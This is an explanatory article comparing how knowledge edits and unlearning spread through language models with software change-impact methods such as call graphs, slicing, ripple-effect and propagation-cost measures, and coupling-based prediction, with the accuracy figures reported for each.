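# How knowledge edits and unlearning spread in language models, tested against software change-impact analysis

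## What does it mean for a change to spread, in software and in a language model?

Change-impact analysis in software engineering identifies which parts of a system a proposed change may affect. Engineers have studied this since the 1980s, because the parts of a program depend on one another and a repair in one place often causes a fault elsewhere. Large language models, the neural networks behind AI chatbots, now raise what looks like a similar problem. Researchers can alter a single fact in a trained model, or try to remove a whole subject from it, and the model's answers to other questions change too.

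Suppose an online shop's program contains a function (a named piece of code that other code can call) that returns the weight of an order in kilograms. A programmer changes it to return grams. The function works as intended, but the code for shipping costs calls it and still multiplies the result by a price per kilogram, so customers pay a thousand times too much for shipping. The invoice is also wrong, although its code never uses the weight and only copies the shipping cost. Seedat (2026), in *Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts*, describes the general task as determining what else is affected when one requirement, configuration value or function changes.

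*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a parallel case in a language model, an edit that changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria. After this edit, the model should give Arabic as the language he mainly speaks. Edited models tended to answer "Syria" instead. They also completed the sentence "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", as if the "not" were absent.

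An engineer can read the shop's program to see which functions call the weight function, because somebody wrote those calls. A language model learns any connection between DiCaprio's citizenship and his language from its training text, and stores it somewhere among billions of numbers. It is therefore an open question whether methods built for designed dependencies predict anything about learned ones.

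### How a prompt becomes an answer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. The account here follows Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The model cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two contributions to every vector:

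*new vector = old vector + attention + feed-forward*

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens in the prompt. The feed-forward part (also called an MLP) works on one token's vector at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector of the prompt's final token into a probability for every possible next token. Given "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a GPT model reliably predicts "Seattle".

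The feed-forward part, which matters most for what follows, consists of two weight matrices, tables of numbers learned in training. The first matrix, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the incoming vector into a new one, the key. Multiplying the key by the second matrix gives another vector, the value, which the layer adds to the token's vector. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix as a memory that, given the key for "Space Needle", returns a value carrying properties of the Space Needle. The layer uses this same matrix for every subject, which is why an edit to one fact can disturb others.

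Researchers write facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, location, Seattle). This format is a convenience for the experimenter, and no part of the network is laid out that way. To test whether a model holds a fact, researchers prompt it with the subject and relation in several wordings and check whether it outputs the object.

### Edits and unlearning

A knowledge edit is a targeted change to a model's weights meant to replace one stored fact with another, so that (DiCaprio, citizenship, United States) becomes (DiCaprio, citizenship, Syria). The methods that recur in this literature first locate a fact and then edit it. To locate facts, Meng and colleagues ran a model normally on a prompt, then ran it again with random noise over the subject's name, which usually spoils the answer. They then repeated the noisy run, restoring one internal vector at a time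 to its value from the normal run. A vector mattered for recalling the fact if restoring it brought back the right answer. Apart from the vectors just before the output, the important ones were in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, and the feed-forward parts supplied most of their effect. The method built on this finding, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), alters the second feed-forward matrix in one such layer so that the subject's key retrieves a new value. *EvoEdit* (2025) describes MEMIT as an extension of ROME to batches of edits, and *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) reports that MEMIT spreads the update over several feed-forward layers.

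Unlearning has a larger target than knowledge editing. It is further training or weight changes intended to remove chosen knowledge from a model without retraining it from scratch, usually because the knowledge comes from private data or copyrighted books, or could help somebody build a weapon. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard formulation, which divides the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which is the rest. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had been trained on the retain set alone. Retraining on that set would achieve this by definition, but it is usually too expensive.

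The simplest substitute is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the model's prediction error on a text, and gradient ascent adjusts them to raise the error on the forget set. Zhang and colleagues found that this soon makes the model produce gibberish. If *p* is the probability that the model currently gives to a forget-set text, gradient ascent minimises the average of log *p*, which has no lower limit, so the push continues at full strength after the model has forgotten the text. Their own method, negative preference optimization (NPO), adapts preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another, by supplying only the rejected response. It minimises the average of (2/β) log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^β), where *p*₀ is the original model's probability for the text and β is a positive constant. This expression cannot fall below zero, and the push fades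 as *p* shrinks.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the vectors inside the model instead of its output. It pushes the vectors for forget-set text towards a random vector and keeps those for retain-set text near their original values (*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, 2026). *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes RMU as one of the most widely used unlearning methods. RMU comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which tests models for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

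### Wanted propagation and collateral damage

Some of the changes that follow an edit should happen. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the RippleEdits benchmark, uses the example of Lionel Messi, whose league and country of residence both changed when he moved to Inter Miami. These changes are wanted propagation. A change to knowledge that should have stayed the same, such as Messi's birthplace, is collateral damage.

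Some definitions of editing do not allow for the difference. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring edits, gives the goal as storing the new triple "without changing any other aspect of the model's knowledge". Taken literally, that forbids the step from Syria to Arabic. A fact changed alone can also conflict with related facts the model still holds. In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026), researchers forced an otherwise unaltered model to begin its answer with the claim that the actress Kelly McGillis is a citizen of Austria. The model then called this incorrect, noted that she was born in New York, and concluded that she is a citizen of the United States.

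*Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2024) measured the collateral damage from editing people's citizenship. It used MEMIT to make the edits in five open models, then tested the models on the same people's birthplace and field of work. Accuracy on birthplace fell by 21 to 23 percentage points in Llama 2, Mistral and Mistral-instruct, did not change in GPT-J, and rose by 2 points in Llama 2-chat. Accuracy on field of work fell by 22 to 34 points in the first three models and by 5 in GPT-J, and rose by 4 in Llama 2-chat. GPT-J had little accuracy to lose on field of work, since it was right only 18% of the time before the edit and 13% after. Even so, the same kind of edit, made with the same method, did very different amounts of damage in different models, so its wording alone is not enough to predict how far it will spread.

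Real output does not always fit one of the two classes. *MetaKE* (2026) reproduces what Llama 3 wrote after an edit that made Tapio Kantanen a citizen of Bulgaria. With MEMIT, the model answered a question about his passport by repeating the word "French" dozens of times, which is plain damage. With AlphaEdit, a later method of the same family, it correctly gave him a Bulgarian passport, but also added a birth in Spain, a Bulgarian mother and a research project on Bulgarian sheep breeds. These added details neither follow from the edit nor contradict it. Models of this size also invent biographies without any editing, so the details are weak evidence about what the edit did.

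Unlearning makes the boundary even less clear, since the forget set is usually only a sample of what should be removed. In *LACUNA* (2026), a criterion for success is that forgetting extends to paraphrases not used in unlearning. The WMDP work has a broader aim, which is to remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge using limited examples. Some spread is therefore intended, and *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) calls too little of it under-forgetting and too much over-forgetting. How far forgetting should spread is partly a matter of choice. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that loses virology and gets worse at questions about allergies. They also relay an argument that some of this is unavoidable, because a model can rebuild a removed capability from harmless fragments, so a clean removal would have to remove the fragments too. A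 survey, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), lists deciding what to erase and what to preserve as an open problem.

Researchers use the phrase "ripple effect" in incompatible ways. For Cohen and colleagues, the ripple effect of an edit is the set of further triples that the model needs to add, change or delete to match the new state of the world. A strong ripple is therefore desirable, and *RIPPLECOT* (2024) aims to amplify it. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, published the same year, treats it as harm to reduce. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, also reserve the term for unintended changes, including changes to facts with no visible connection to the edit, such as when an edit about politics changes an answer about music. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*,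 measure ripples by how many correct answers become wrong. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, use both senses, which they call positive and negative ripples.

Software engineers were using the term "ripple effect" decades earlier, and they also used a second term, "side effect". *A survey of code-based change impact analysis techniques* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2012) says that a side effect occurs when a change puts the software into an erroneous state, while "ripple effect" concerns how likely a change in one module is to cause problems in the rest. From here on, "ripple effect" means any change, wanted or not, beyond the part that somebody deliberately changed.

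### Scoring a prediction

An impact analysis produces a predicted impact set, the parts that it expects the change to affect. (Li and colleagues call it the estimated impact set.) The actual impact set contains the parts that the change does affect. Two fractions compare them:

*precision = number of parts in both sets ÷ number of parts in the predicted set*

*recall = number of parts in both sets ÷ number of parts in the actual set*

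In the shop example, an engineer lists everything that calls the weight function, directly or through other code, and gets five parts: the shipping cost, the invoice, the carrier's label, an audit log and a timer. The first three go wrong, but the log only records that the function ran and the timer only measures how long it took, so neither is affected. A monthly report also goes wrong, but the engineer misses it because it reads stored weights from a database and never calls the function. Three of the five predictions were right, for a precision of 60%, and they cover three of the four parts affected, for a recall of 75%. Low precision wastes the engineer's time, and low recall lets faults reach the customer.

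Software papers use "actual" in two senses. Li and colleagues mean the parts that programmers modify to complete the change, and they note that this set is not unique, since programmers can carry out the same request in several ways. *A Learning Algorithm for Change Impact Prediction* (2015) means the parts whose behaviour the change affects when the program runs. Only the run-time sense fits a language model, because nobody adjusts the weights after an edit to make DiCaprio's language consistent with it. The edit alone determines whether the language the model gives for him changes.

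Even so, the sets are harder to determine in a model. A program has a finite list of functions, but nobody can list everything a model knows, so recall depends on which questions the experimenter asks. Cohen and colleagues check facts within two steps of the edited one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues go out to five steps, with up to 30 sampled facts at each distance. Effects also vary in size. A changed matrix can slightly shift many probabilities without altering the top answer, so the experimenter has to decide how large a shift counts as an effect. Baser and colleagues avoid choosing a cutoff by measuring how far the probability of each original answer moves and testing whether it moves more for facts with higher predicted risk. They use Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones.

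Unlearning may change a model's answers without changing the underlying knowledge. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports evidence that gradient ascent raises the error on the forget set but leaves the internal representations largely intact. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that emphasizing keywords in the prompt could bring back supposedly forgotten knowledge.

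### Code and weights

The comparison between software impact analysis and changes to a model's weights is this reference's own. A search found no study that applies a software impact measure to weight edits, so the evidence comes from two separate literatures. Most of the editing and unlearning experiments used open models with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters, and their results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

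Existing impact analysis for deep learning examines a program's source code. *Automated Change Impact Analysis for Deep Learning Programs* (Bhatia, 2024) collected code changes from GitHub projects that use Keras, a library for building neural networks, and combined patterns of past changes with rules from experts to predict what else a programmer would need to alter. The combined method reached an average recall of 93%. It applies to the lines of code that set the number and type of layers or how training proceeds. ROME and RMU instead change the weights, the numbers that training produces, without changing the source code, so an analysis of that code would not detect their edits.

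## How do software engineers predict what a change will affect?

Change-impact analysis assumes that changing one part of a program can affect the parts that depend on it, directly or indirectly, so an engineer who knows the dependencies can list the parts at risk. The methods differ mainly in how they find the dependencies. Some use the source code, and some use a record of what the program does when it runs. Others compare the wording of different parts, or check which parts programmers have changed together.

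All of these methods need a starting point, which can be hard to find because a request such as "stop charging twice for gift wrap" does not name a function. *Lecture 4. Impact Analysis (Ch. 6)*, a set of university course notes, describes two ways to locate the code. An engineer can search for likely words, which fails if the original programmer chose different ones. The engineer can also run the program twice, once using the feature and once not. Code that runs only the first time probably implements the feature. (Meng and colleagues compared runs in a similar way to locate facts in GPT.) The code the engineer finds is the starting impact set, and the analysis works outwards from it.

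### Call graphs, slices and traces

A call graph has a node for each function and an arrow from one function to another if the first may call the second. In the online shop, an arrow runs from the shipping-cost function to the weight function.

Engineers differ in which direction they follow the arrows. *Lecture 4. Impact Analysis (Ch. 6)* gives the basic rule that a change to a function may affect every function it calls, directly or through others. This covers cases where a changed function passes new inputs to the functions below it. It would miss the shop's fault, which spread from the weight function back to its callers through the number it returned. The course notes list this as a weakness, since a call graph holds no information about what flows back when a function returns. Seedat therefore reverses the arrows so that a change reaches the callers. An engineer can also follow them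 both ways and accept a longer list of functions to check.

Following every chain of dependencies to its end tends to overestimate a change's impact, so engineers commonly shorten the resulting list in one of two ways. They set a maximum distance and ignore anything further away, or they check each neighbour of the changed part by hand and continue only from those that the change affects.

Program slicing is finer-grained because it works on single statements. It uses a graph with two kinds of links. A data dependency connects a statement to the one that computed a value it uses, and a control dependency connects a statement to the condition that decides whether it runs. In the course notes' example, a short program reads a number X, computes Y and Z with formulas that depend on whether X is negative, zero or positive, and prints both. The static slice for the printed Y excludes every assignment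 to Z and contains six statements: the one that reads X, two tests of X, and three assignments to Y. If X is −1, only the first assignment to Y runs, and the dynamic slice for that input has three statements.

These slices show what could have caused an error in Y. To find the effects of a change, an engineer follows the same links in the opposite direction. A change to one of the formulas for Z can affect only the statement that prints Z. In the shop, slicing would rule out the audit log and the timer, because neither uses the number that the weight function returns. Precision would rise from 60% to 100%, but recall would stay at 75%, because slicing finds no link to the monthly report either.

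Execution traces also narrow the list, by recording which functions call and return to which during a real run. Engineers can add the recording code even if they have only the compiled program. When a function changes, the predicted impact set contains that function, every function that runs after it begins, and every function it returns into. The example in *Lecture 4. Impact Analysis (Ch. 6)* is a change to a function E, which C calls. The call graph shows that both A and B may call C, so an engineer can't tell from it whether the effect continues into A, B, both or neither. In the recorded run, E called nothing and returned into C, A and the main function M, so the predicted set is M, A, C and E.

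The trace excludes B only for that run. If B calls C when a customer pays by voucher, and nobody recorded a voucher payment, the analysis misses that a change to C can affect B. Traces are also precise only because some parts of a program don't run each time. In the GPT models that Meng and colleagues edited, every prompt passes through every layer, so a record of only which parts ran would exclude nothing.

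### The ripple-effect measure

The methods so far list the parts of a program that a change could affect. A second tradition instead scores each module (a self-contained unit of a program) by how far changes to it could spread. It goes back to *Ripple effect analysis of software maintenance* (Yau, Collofello and MacGregor, 1978). Yau (1984) gives the formulas in *Methodology for Software Maintenance*.

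The calculation starts from a single variable definition, which is a place where the program gives a variable a value. The analyst first traces which of the module's interface variables, those visible to other modules, a change to that definition would affect. Next comes the set of other modules that use those variables. Adding up the complexity of these modules gives the cost of a change to definition *i*, here written *L*(*i*). The ripple effect of the module is the average of these costs, weighted by the probability *P*(*i*) that a programmer will change definition *i*:

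*ripple effect of a module = sum over all definitions of P(i) × L(i)*

In the same way, averaging the modules' scores, weighted by how likely each module is to change, gives a score for the whole program. Yau defines logical stability as 1 divided by the ripple effect, so a module whose changes spread widely has low stability.

*Computation of Ripple Effect Measures for Software* (Black, 2001) rewrote this calculation with matrices, which makes the separate steps visible. The worked example in *Lecture 4. Impact Analysis (Ch. 6)* has a module m1 with three lines. Line 1 computes *a* from *b*, line 2 computes *d* from *a*, and line 3 returns *d*. The variable *a* is global, so other modules can read it. Module m2 reads *a*, and module m3 calls m1 and receives *d*.

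The calculation uses four matrices, and the first three contain only zeros and ones. *V* is a single row with one entry for each occurrence of a variable in the module, and an entry is 1 if the occurrence counts as a definition. Assignments, values read as input, values passed to or from another module, and global variables all count as definitions. In m1, *V* has three 1s, for *a* in line 1, *d* in line 2 and *a* in line 2, the last because *a* is global. *Z* has a row and a column for each occurrence, with a 1 wherever the value in the row flows to the occurrence in the column within the same module. *X* has a row for each occurrence and a column for each module, with a 1 if the value passes directly to that module. *C* lists each module's McCabe cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through its code.

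Multiplying *Z* by *X*, and treating any positive result as 1, shows which modules each occurrence can reach by any route. For the three definitions in m1, the result is:

| Definition in m1 | Reaches m1 | Reaches m2 | Reaches m3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* in line 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *d* in line 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *a* in line 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Multiplying by *V* produces the totals in the last row. Multiplying those by *C*, with the complexity of m2 and m3 set to 1, gives 4. Dividing by the number of definitions gives the ripple effect:

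*ripple effect of m1 = (V × Z × X × C) ÷ number of definitions = 4 ÷ 3 = 1.33*

The division assumes that a programmer is equally likely to change any of the three definitions. With all complexities at 1, a change to one of them can reach 1.33 other modules on average. The logical stability of m1 is the reciprocal of that average, 0.75.

A module's ripple effect can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. It combines how far a change could spread with how hard the affected code is to work on. If m3 had a complexity of 10, the same flows would give a ripple effect of 31 ÷ 3, or 10.3. Yau also defined a normalized version, which adds the module's own complexity to its ripple effect and divides the sum by the complexity of the whole program. If all three modules have complexity 1, that gives 2.33 ÷ 3, or 0.78, and the normalized stability is 1 − 0.78 = 0.22.

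The score also leaves out which modules a change to *d* can reach, which the table shows. An engineer can use the 1.33 only to compare m1 with other modules. The score is therefore more useful for deciding which module to handle carefully than for deciding what to check after a particular change.

Black mainly wanted to make the measure practical to compute. She approximated one of the matrices, which greatly simplified the work, and built a tool called REST to calculate the scores. Its scores correlated highly with those from the original algorithm, but their link to maintainers' sense of a change's impact was "less than clear-cut".

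### Propagation cost

Propagation cost measures a whole system, and calculating it requires only a record of which parts depend on which. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin defined it in earlier work, and *Hidden Structure* (Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak, 2014) sets out the calculation.

Take four modules, where A calls B, B calls C, and D stands alone. The analyst draws up a matrix with a row and a column for each module and puts a 1 where the row's module depends directly on the column's. This matrix has two 1s, for A on B and for B on C. Multiplying the matrix by itself finds the dependencies that take two steps, and here there is one, A on C. A third multiplication finds nothing, since the system has no chain of three steps. The analyst combines these results, counts each module as reaching itself, and gets what Baldwin and colleagues call the visibility matrix:

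| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Propagation cost is the filled share of this matrix:

*propagation cost = number of filled cells ÷ (number of modules)² = 7 ÷ 16 = 44%*

A row shows what a module depends on, and a column shows what depends on it. Column C has three filled cells, so a change to C can affect A, B and C itself. Column A has one, so a change to A can affect only A. Dependencies therefore have a direction. If the analyst treated every link as running both ways, A, B and C would all reach one another, and the figure would rise to 10 of 16 cells, or 62.5%. Baldwin and colleagues give direction as a reason not to borrow the methods of social network analysis, which mostly assume that links run both ways.

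The 44% is the average share of the system that a change to one module could affect, with a range from 25% for A or D to 75% for C. It is an upper estimate because the calculation assumes that every dependency passes on every change, and the dependency between the shop's audit log and its weight function doesn't do that.

In real systems, a change can spread mainly through indirect dependencies. Baldwin and colleagues compared an early version of the Mozilla browser suite with a large commercial program. The two scored almost the same on a standard coupling measure, at 5.39 and 4.86. When the researchers included indirect dependencies, they found a group of 561 Mozilla files, a third of the total, that all depended on one another, directly or indirectly. Another 448 files depended on this group, so a change to any of the 561 could reach 1,009 files, about 60% of the system. In the commercial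 program, the largest such group held only 3.5% of the files.

Most of the 1,286 software releases in the study, from 17 applications, had one dominant group like Mozilla's. If a change falls inside such a group, a list of everything reachable from it includes so much of the program that it hardly narrows the search. Engineers then need other evidence about which dependencies matter.

### Four kinds of coupling

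Fregnan, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey on Software Coupling Relations and Tools*, sort the evidence into four kinds of coupling: structural, dynamic, semantic and logical. Other researchers call semantic coupling "conceptual" and logical coupling "evolutionary", and those names are clearer here.

Structural coupling comes from the source code. Call graphs, static slicing, the ripple-effect measure and propagation cost all rely on it. A classification by Myers, reproduced by Fregnan and colleagues, ranks links between modules in six levels by their effect on maintainability. At the worst level, one module directly alters the contents of another, while at the best, modules pass each other only simple values that the receiver uses.

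Structural coupling is based on code, so it misses any dependency that exists outside the code. Seedat collects several such dependencies from real systems. Monitoring software often raises an alert when a named measurement crosses a limit, and the alert is defined in a different repository from the code that produces the measurement. If a programmer renames the measurement, the alert finds no data and never goes off, and no error message appears. In March 2023, an automatic security update to the operating system that runs the services of Datadog, a monitoring company, took 50 to 60% of its server nodes offline. The services' code did not mention the operating-system image, so analyzing that code could not have revealed the dependency.

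Engineers measure dynamic coupling by running the program and counting the calls it makes. This requires a working program, code that records the calls, and realistic inputs. It shows which of the possible calls happen in practice but misses any that the inputs did not trigger, such as those in a tax calculation that runs once a year.

Conceptual coupling is the similarity between the vocabularies of two parts of a program. A tool collects the names, comments and documentation from each part, converts them into a vector, and measures the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is close to 1 for very similar texts and 0 for texts with nothing in common. This requires no analysis of how the code works, so a tool can also compare a requirement written in English with a Java class. It helps a programmer who renames `CustomerAccount` find `CustomerAccountService` and `CustomerAccountRepository`.

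However, unrelated parts can have similar names, and related parts can have different ones. In Seedat's example of a payment system, changing the payment time limit affects a function called `completeOrder`, whose text contains nothing about time limits.

Engineers infer evolutionary coupling from a project's history. Version-control systems such as Git store changes in batches called commits, and files that often appear in the same commit are probably related. *Change Coupling Between Software Artifacts*, by Oliva and Gerosa, gives an example in which programmers changed file A in four commits and file B in nine, with three commits in common. The number of shared commits is called the pair's support. Dividing the support by the number of commits that changed each file gives two confidence values. Three of the four commits that changed A also changed B, or 75%, but only three of the nine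 that changed B also changed A, or 33%. A change to A is therefore a fairly strong sign that B needs attention, while a change to B is a weak sign that A does. Engineers normally require a minimum support as well, because two files that each changed only once, in the same commit, have a confidence of 100%.

A project's change history can reveal links that neither the code nor the vocabulary shows. Oliva and Gerosa mention classes that change together with configuration or build files, and pairs of files that implement the same algorithm separately, so a correction to one requires a correction to the other. The method needs a long record, which a new project lacks. It also depends on programmers' habits, because saving a week of unrelated work in one commit makes all those files look related.

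Evolutionary coupling is also limited as a comparison for language models because it records what programmers edited, not what went wrong. Repairing the shop's shipping cost also repaired the invoice without any edit to the invoice code, so the commit history would not show that changing the weight function can affect invoices.

### Combining text and dependencies

Since vocabulary and code structure miss different things, an analysis could use both. Seedat proposed such a method in June 2026. It represents a system as a graph of requirements, configuration values, functions and tests, with links such as those between a configuration value and each function that reads it. The method then gives each part two scores for a proposed change.

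The first score, *s*, is the similarity between the part's text and the text of the changed part. The second, *p*, measures how much of the change reaches the part through the graph:

*p = γ(eM) + γ²(eM²) + … + γᴷ(eMᴷ)*

Here *e* is a row of zeros with a single 1 for the changed part. The matrix *M* passes impact from each part to its direct dependents, so *eM* shows what the change reaches in one step, *eM²* in two steps, and so on up to a maximum of *K* steps. The constant *γ* lies between 0 and 1, so the effect weakens at each step. Seedat rescales *p* to lie between 0 and 1 and combines the two scores:

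*impact = λs + (1 − λ)p*

The weight *λ* sets how much the method relies on text versus dependencies, from only dependencies at 0 to only text at 1. The predicted impact set contains every part that scores above a chosen cutoff.

Suppose a programmer changes C in the four-module system and *γ* is 0.5. Before rescaling, B's dependency score is 0.5 and A's is 0.25. D's is 0 because no link connects it to C. If D's text has a similarity of 0.6 to C's and *λ* is 0.5, D's combined score is 0.3, so the method can still flag it. Propagation cost counts A and B equally as reachable and cannot flag D.

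Seedat's payment system has examples of both gaps. The change to the time limit spreads from the requirement to the configuration value, then to the function that processes payments, and then to `completeOrder`, which calls that function. Text similarity alone gives `completeOrder` a score of zero. Some other affected parts were helper functions that the changed code calls. Only their text could identify them, because the graph passes impact from a function to its callers and never to the functions it calls. In a trial of five changes to this system, which has only 13 parts, combining the graph with text similarity found every affected part but flagged many unaffected ones too. An engineer can also see the path by which impact reached each part and check whether the prediction makes sense.

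The numbers in *M* and the constant *γ* are assumptions, though, and they do not always match how faults behave. Each row of *M* divides one unit of impact among a part's dependents. Suppose that two functions call the changed one, and that the first has ten callers of its own while the second has one. Each of the ten then scores a tenth as much as the second function's single caller, although sharing a dependency with nine other functions does not protect a function from a wrong input. Scores also weaken steadily with distance, but the shop's invoice, which is one step further from the weight function than the shipping cost is, is wrong by exactly as much. It is reasonable to give distant parts lower scores because a change is less likely to reach them, but a fault that does reach them need not be any smaller. Seedat suggests replacing the fixed values in *M* with weights learned from records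 of which parts changed together.

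## How accurate are those predictions in software?

Researchers check impact predictions in two ways. Most take a past commit from a project's history, give the method one of the parts that programmers changed, and see whether it predicts the others. A few change a program themselves, run it, and record what goes wrong. Only the second test uses the run-time sense of "affected", which is the sense that fits a language model.

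Both tests produce a precision and a recall, which researchers often combine into one number, the F-measure:

*F-measure = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

In the online shop, a precision of 60% and a recall of 75% give an F-measure of 67%. The F-measure is low if either figure is low, so an engineer can't get a good score by listing every function. If a change affects four of 1,000 functions and the engineer lists them all, recall is 100%, but precision is 0.4% and the F-measure is 0.8%.

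### What programmers change together

In *Using Coupling Measurement for Impact Analysis in Object-Oriented Systems*, Briand, Wüst and Lounis (1999) reported an early test on a commercial C++ system with several years of change records. They identified which kinds of coupling between classes (bundles of functions and data) were significantly related to ripple effects, then ranked the classes by their probability of containing a ripple effect. According to *Blending Conceptual and Evolutionary Couplings to Support Change Impact Analysis*, by Kagdi, Gethers and colleagues, the coupling measures could focus the search and save effort, but a substantial number of ripple effects lay outside the highly coupled classes.

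Hassan (2004), in *Mining Software Repositories to Assist Developers and Support Managers*, replayed more than 50,000 past changes to five large C programs: three operating systems, the Postgres database and the GCC compiler. Each replay starts from one changed part, meaning a function, variable or data type. A tool suggests other parts to change, and a simulated developer keeps the correct suggestions and asks the tool about each of those in turn. When the tool has no more correct suggestions, a simulated colleague who knows the whole change supplies a missing part and the search continues. Recall is the share of parts that the tool found without the colleague.

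In work with Richard Holt on the same five programs, Hassan found that code structure (which functions call each other and which variables and data types they use) accounted for only 42% of the parts to which a change should have spread. Being in the same file was a better guide, but a tool that relies on it can never point to another file. Past co-changes were the best practical guide, and Hassan tried several rules for using them:

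| The tool suggests a part if it changed with the given part... | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than 60% of the time | 50% | 41% | 45% |
| more than 80% of the time | 66% | 28% | 39% |
| in the past 2 months | 41% | 39% | 40% |
| in the past 6 months | 24% | 57% | 34% |
| more than 80% of the time, or 70% if in the same file | 49% | 51% | 50% |
| more than 70% of the time, or 60% if linked by code structure | 42% | 46% | 44% |

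Even the best rule missed half of the parts, and half of its suggestions were wrong. That is a weak result for a fairly easy test, since the simulated developer never follows up a wrong suggestion. The ranking of the rules also depends on how serious missed parts are compared with wrong suggestions. When Hassan counted recall as twice as important as precision, the six-month rule (45%) overtook the 60% rule (43%).

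*On the Link between Structural Dependencies and Software Changes* (Oliva, 2016) studied code structure alone, in 77,286 snapshots of 45 Java projects from the Apache Software Foundation. When class A depended on class B and programmers changed B, they changed A along with it only 32% of the time on average. This rate was around 20% higher than for classes without such a dependency.

Oliva also trained classifiers to predict co-changes from the dependencies between classes. The most useful inputs included the length of the path between two classes and the numbers of type imports, method calls and references, but the classifiers were often inaccurate. Many commits changed classes with no dependency between them. He concluded that structural dependencies "seem not to be the main player" in how changes spread, and suspected that conceptual coupling, the similarity in vocabulary between classes,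 explains more.

Kagdi and colleagues tested how well conceptual coupling predicts changes, alone and combined with evolutionary coupling. In four open-source systems, they computed conceptual coupling from one release and evolutionary coupling from earlier commits, then tested both on later commits. One bug fix in the Apache web server changed three files. Given the first file, conceptual coupling ranked the second file 1st and the third 91st, while evolutionary coupling ranked them 16th and 2nd. A five-file list drawn from the two rankings included both files.

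Over all the Apache test commits, with five suggestions each, the results were:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual coupling | 15% | 28% | 20% |
| Evolutionary coupling | 18% | 38% | 24% |
| Both | 21% | 43% | 28% |

The combined list is no longer than the other two, so the gain comes from the methods finding different files. The two methods overlapped on at most 46% of the correct files that either found, across all systems and list lengths. Keeping only the files that both methods suggested did worse than merging their lists in every comparison. The benefit of merging varied. In ArgoUML, a diagramming tool, merging with a list of five suggestions gave the same precision as conceptual coupling alone (11%) and raised recall only from 17% to 19%.

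A later study by the same group reported larger gains, with an F-measure that rose from 3% to 17% in one comparison and from 9% to 30% in another. Absolute accuracy was still low, partly because the Apache fix left only two files to find, which capped the precision of a fifty-file list at 4%. With fifty suggestions, the combined method reached 78% recall and 4% precision on Apache. Predicting single functions was harder than predicting files. In KOffice, an office suite, five suggested functions had a precision of 14% and a recall of 10%.

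All of these studies check predictions against changes programmers made in the past. This favours evolutionary coupling, because the method bases its predictions on the same habits that produced those changes. The changes also contain mistakes, such as commits that mix unrelated work or omit a necessary change.

### What breaks when the program changes

Musco, Monperrus and Preux (2016), in *A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing*, made about 17,000 small changes, one at a time, to ten open-source Java programs and ran the program's tests after each one, so they did not need a commit history. The changes, called mutations, were mechanical, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus or another arithmetic operator, or "less than" with a different comparison. The tests that failed after a change were its actual impact set. To predict that set, the researchers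 started at the changed method (a function inside a class), followed the call graph backwards to everything that could lead to it, and kept the tests they reached.

This is the closest software counterpart to editing a fact in a language model and measuring what else changes. In both cases, a researcher makes one known change and observes its effects, including those no programmer would have thought to look for. The program's tests correspond to the questions asked of an edited model.

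Musco and colleagues give an example of a change to a multiplication method. A method that computes powers calls the multiplication method, so the graph predicts that the tests for both will fail. In fact, the multiplication test fails but the powers test passes. A third test also fails, for a method that calls multiplication through reflection, a Java feature that lets a program choose which method to call at run time. A graph drawn from the source code has no link for such a call. So precision and recall are both 50%.

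The researchers compared several call graphs. The basic one records only calls. In Java, a class can replace a method that it inherits from another class, so a call may end up at a different version from the one the code names. The second graph adds links for these replacements. The third also adds fields, variables that one method can write and another can read. Averaging the published results for each project and type of mutation gives these figures:

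| Call graph | Precision | Recall | F-measure | Changes for which it predicted every failing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls only | 59% | 69% | 41% | 61% |
| Calls and inheritance | 45% | 84% | 41% | 76% |
| Calls, inheritance and fields | 38% | 86% | 35% | 80% |

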